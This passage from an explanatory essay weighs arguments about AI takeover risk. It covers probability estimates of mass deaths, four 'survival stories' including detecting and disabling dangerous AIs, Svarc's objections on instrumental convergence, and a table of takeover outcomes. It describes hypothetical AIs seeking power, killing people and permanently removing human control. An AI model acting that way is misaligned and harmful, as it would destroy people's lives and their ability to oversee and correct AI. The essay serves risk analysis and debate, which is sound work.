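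The critics' estimates make the last part of the work, reducing the risk from 50% to 5%, much harder. Christiano thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. If he is right, an unaligned AI that is certain to take over comes close to Yudkowsky's limit of a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths. To reduce that risk to 5%, its makers would have to cut the chance of a takeover to about 10%, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. They might start that step with no progress on alignment, and it would take nearly all of the effort.

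If the critics are right, survivors would be poor evidence that anyone had solved alignment. Yudkowsky's full standard is harder to meet by luck, because it also requires a decisive feat and good reason beforehand to expect survivors. A guess that aliens might want to buy some humans would hardly count as good reason.

### Conflict without destruction

Philosophers have argued about a broader version of the same question. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from two premises: AIs will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. They then examine four "survival stories", any one of which would make a premise false:

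- Scientific obstacles prevent AIs from becoming that powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- The AIs' goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be about 66%. So moderate disagreements about each story can make people very different in their overall pessimism.

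Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes their case against the story about goals. They argue that companies will build AI workers that promote some people's welfare over others', and that this will bring AIs into serious conflict with people. Svarc replies that nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with people elsewhere, but that this doesn't show states will destroy humanity. According to Svarc, someone who thought they would should describe how, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and the character of those in charge of them.

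Svarc has a similar objection to instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. To show that AIs would destroy humanity, Cappelen and his colleagues would need the stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to seek power even if doing so has that result. They also cite a list of alignment failures to show that a common method of training on human feedback is inadequate, but Svarc notes that half of the examples are older than the method.

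These are fair criticisms of that particular argument, though the causes Greenblatt and Christiano list supply some of the mechanisms Svarc asks for. The comparison with states is also rather optimistic, since many states are strong enough to restrain each other. Yudkowsky mentions a less equal case, in which Europeans reaching the Americas did not find it most profitable to trade peacefully and leave the inhabitants their land. Native Americans did not die out, but enormous numbers of them died, and they lost control of most of two continents.

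Cappelen and his colleagues would count an outcome like that as the destruction of humanity. Their definition includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. Evidence that an AI would leave survivors is therefore not enough to answer their argument.

### Alive but not in control

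The survival bar gives different results for outcomes that most people would call catastrophic:

| After the takeover | Are there survivors? | Do fewer than a billion people die? | Do people control their future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry makes the Earth uninhabitable and everyone dies | No | No | No |
| AIs fight each other, half of humanity dies, and the winner rules the rest | Yes | No | No |
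| Everyone lives comfortably under an AI that nobody can ever remove | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone's body dies, but aliens later revive copies of their minds | That depends on whether the copies count | No, unless the copies count | Probably not |

Christiano and Greenblatt expect some people to survive but do not find this reassuring. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares about humanity building an excellent civilisation. Greenblatt says it would be "totally insane" to depend on an AI's mercy. He thinks moderate disagreements about how many people would die should hardly change how people respond to the risk, because humans would lose control of the future either way.

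Soares agrees about the priorities and says this is why he hasn't studied the question of survival in depth. He mainly wants the universe to have a wonderful future, and a few people on an asteroid would do little toward that. One participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He said that if pessimists tell the public that everyone will almost certainly die, that claim itself has to be true. He compared it to a climate activist's claim that everyone on Earth will soon die if governments miss an emissions target.

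Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that nearly all the continuations he could imagine involved destroying people's bodies, and that most people would call this death even if an AI kept a copy of their brains. But in his exchange with Christiano, he accepted that it might be misleading not to mention the copies at all, and he considered adding a footnote.
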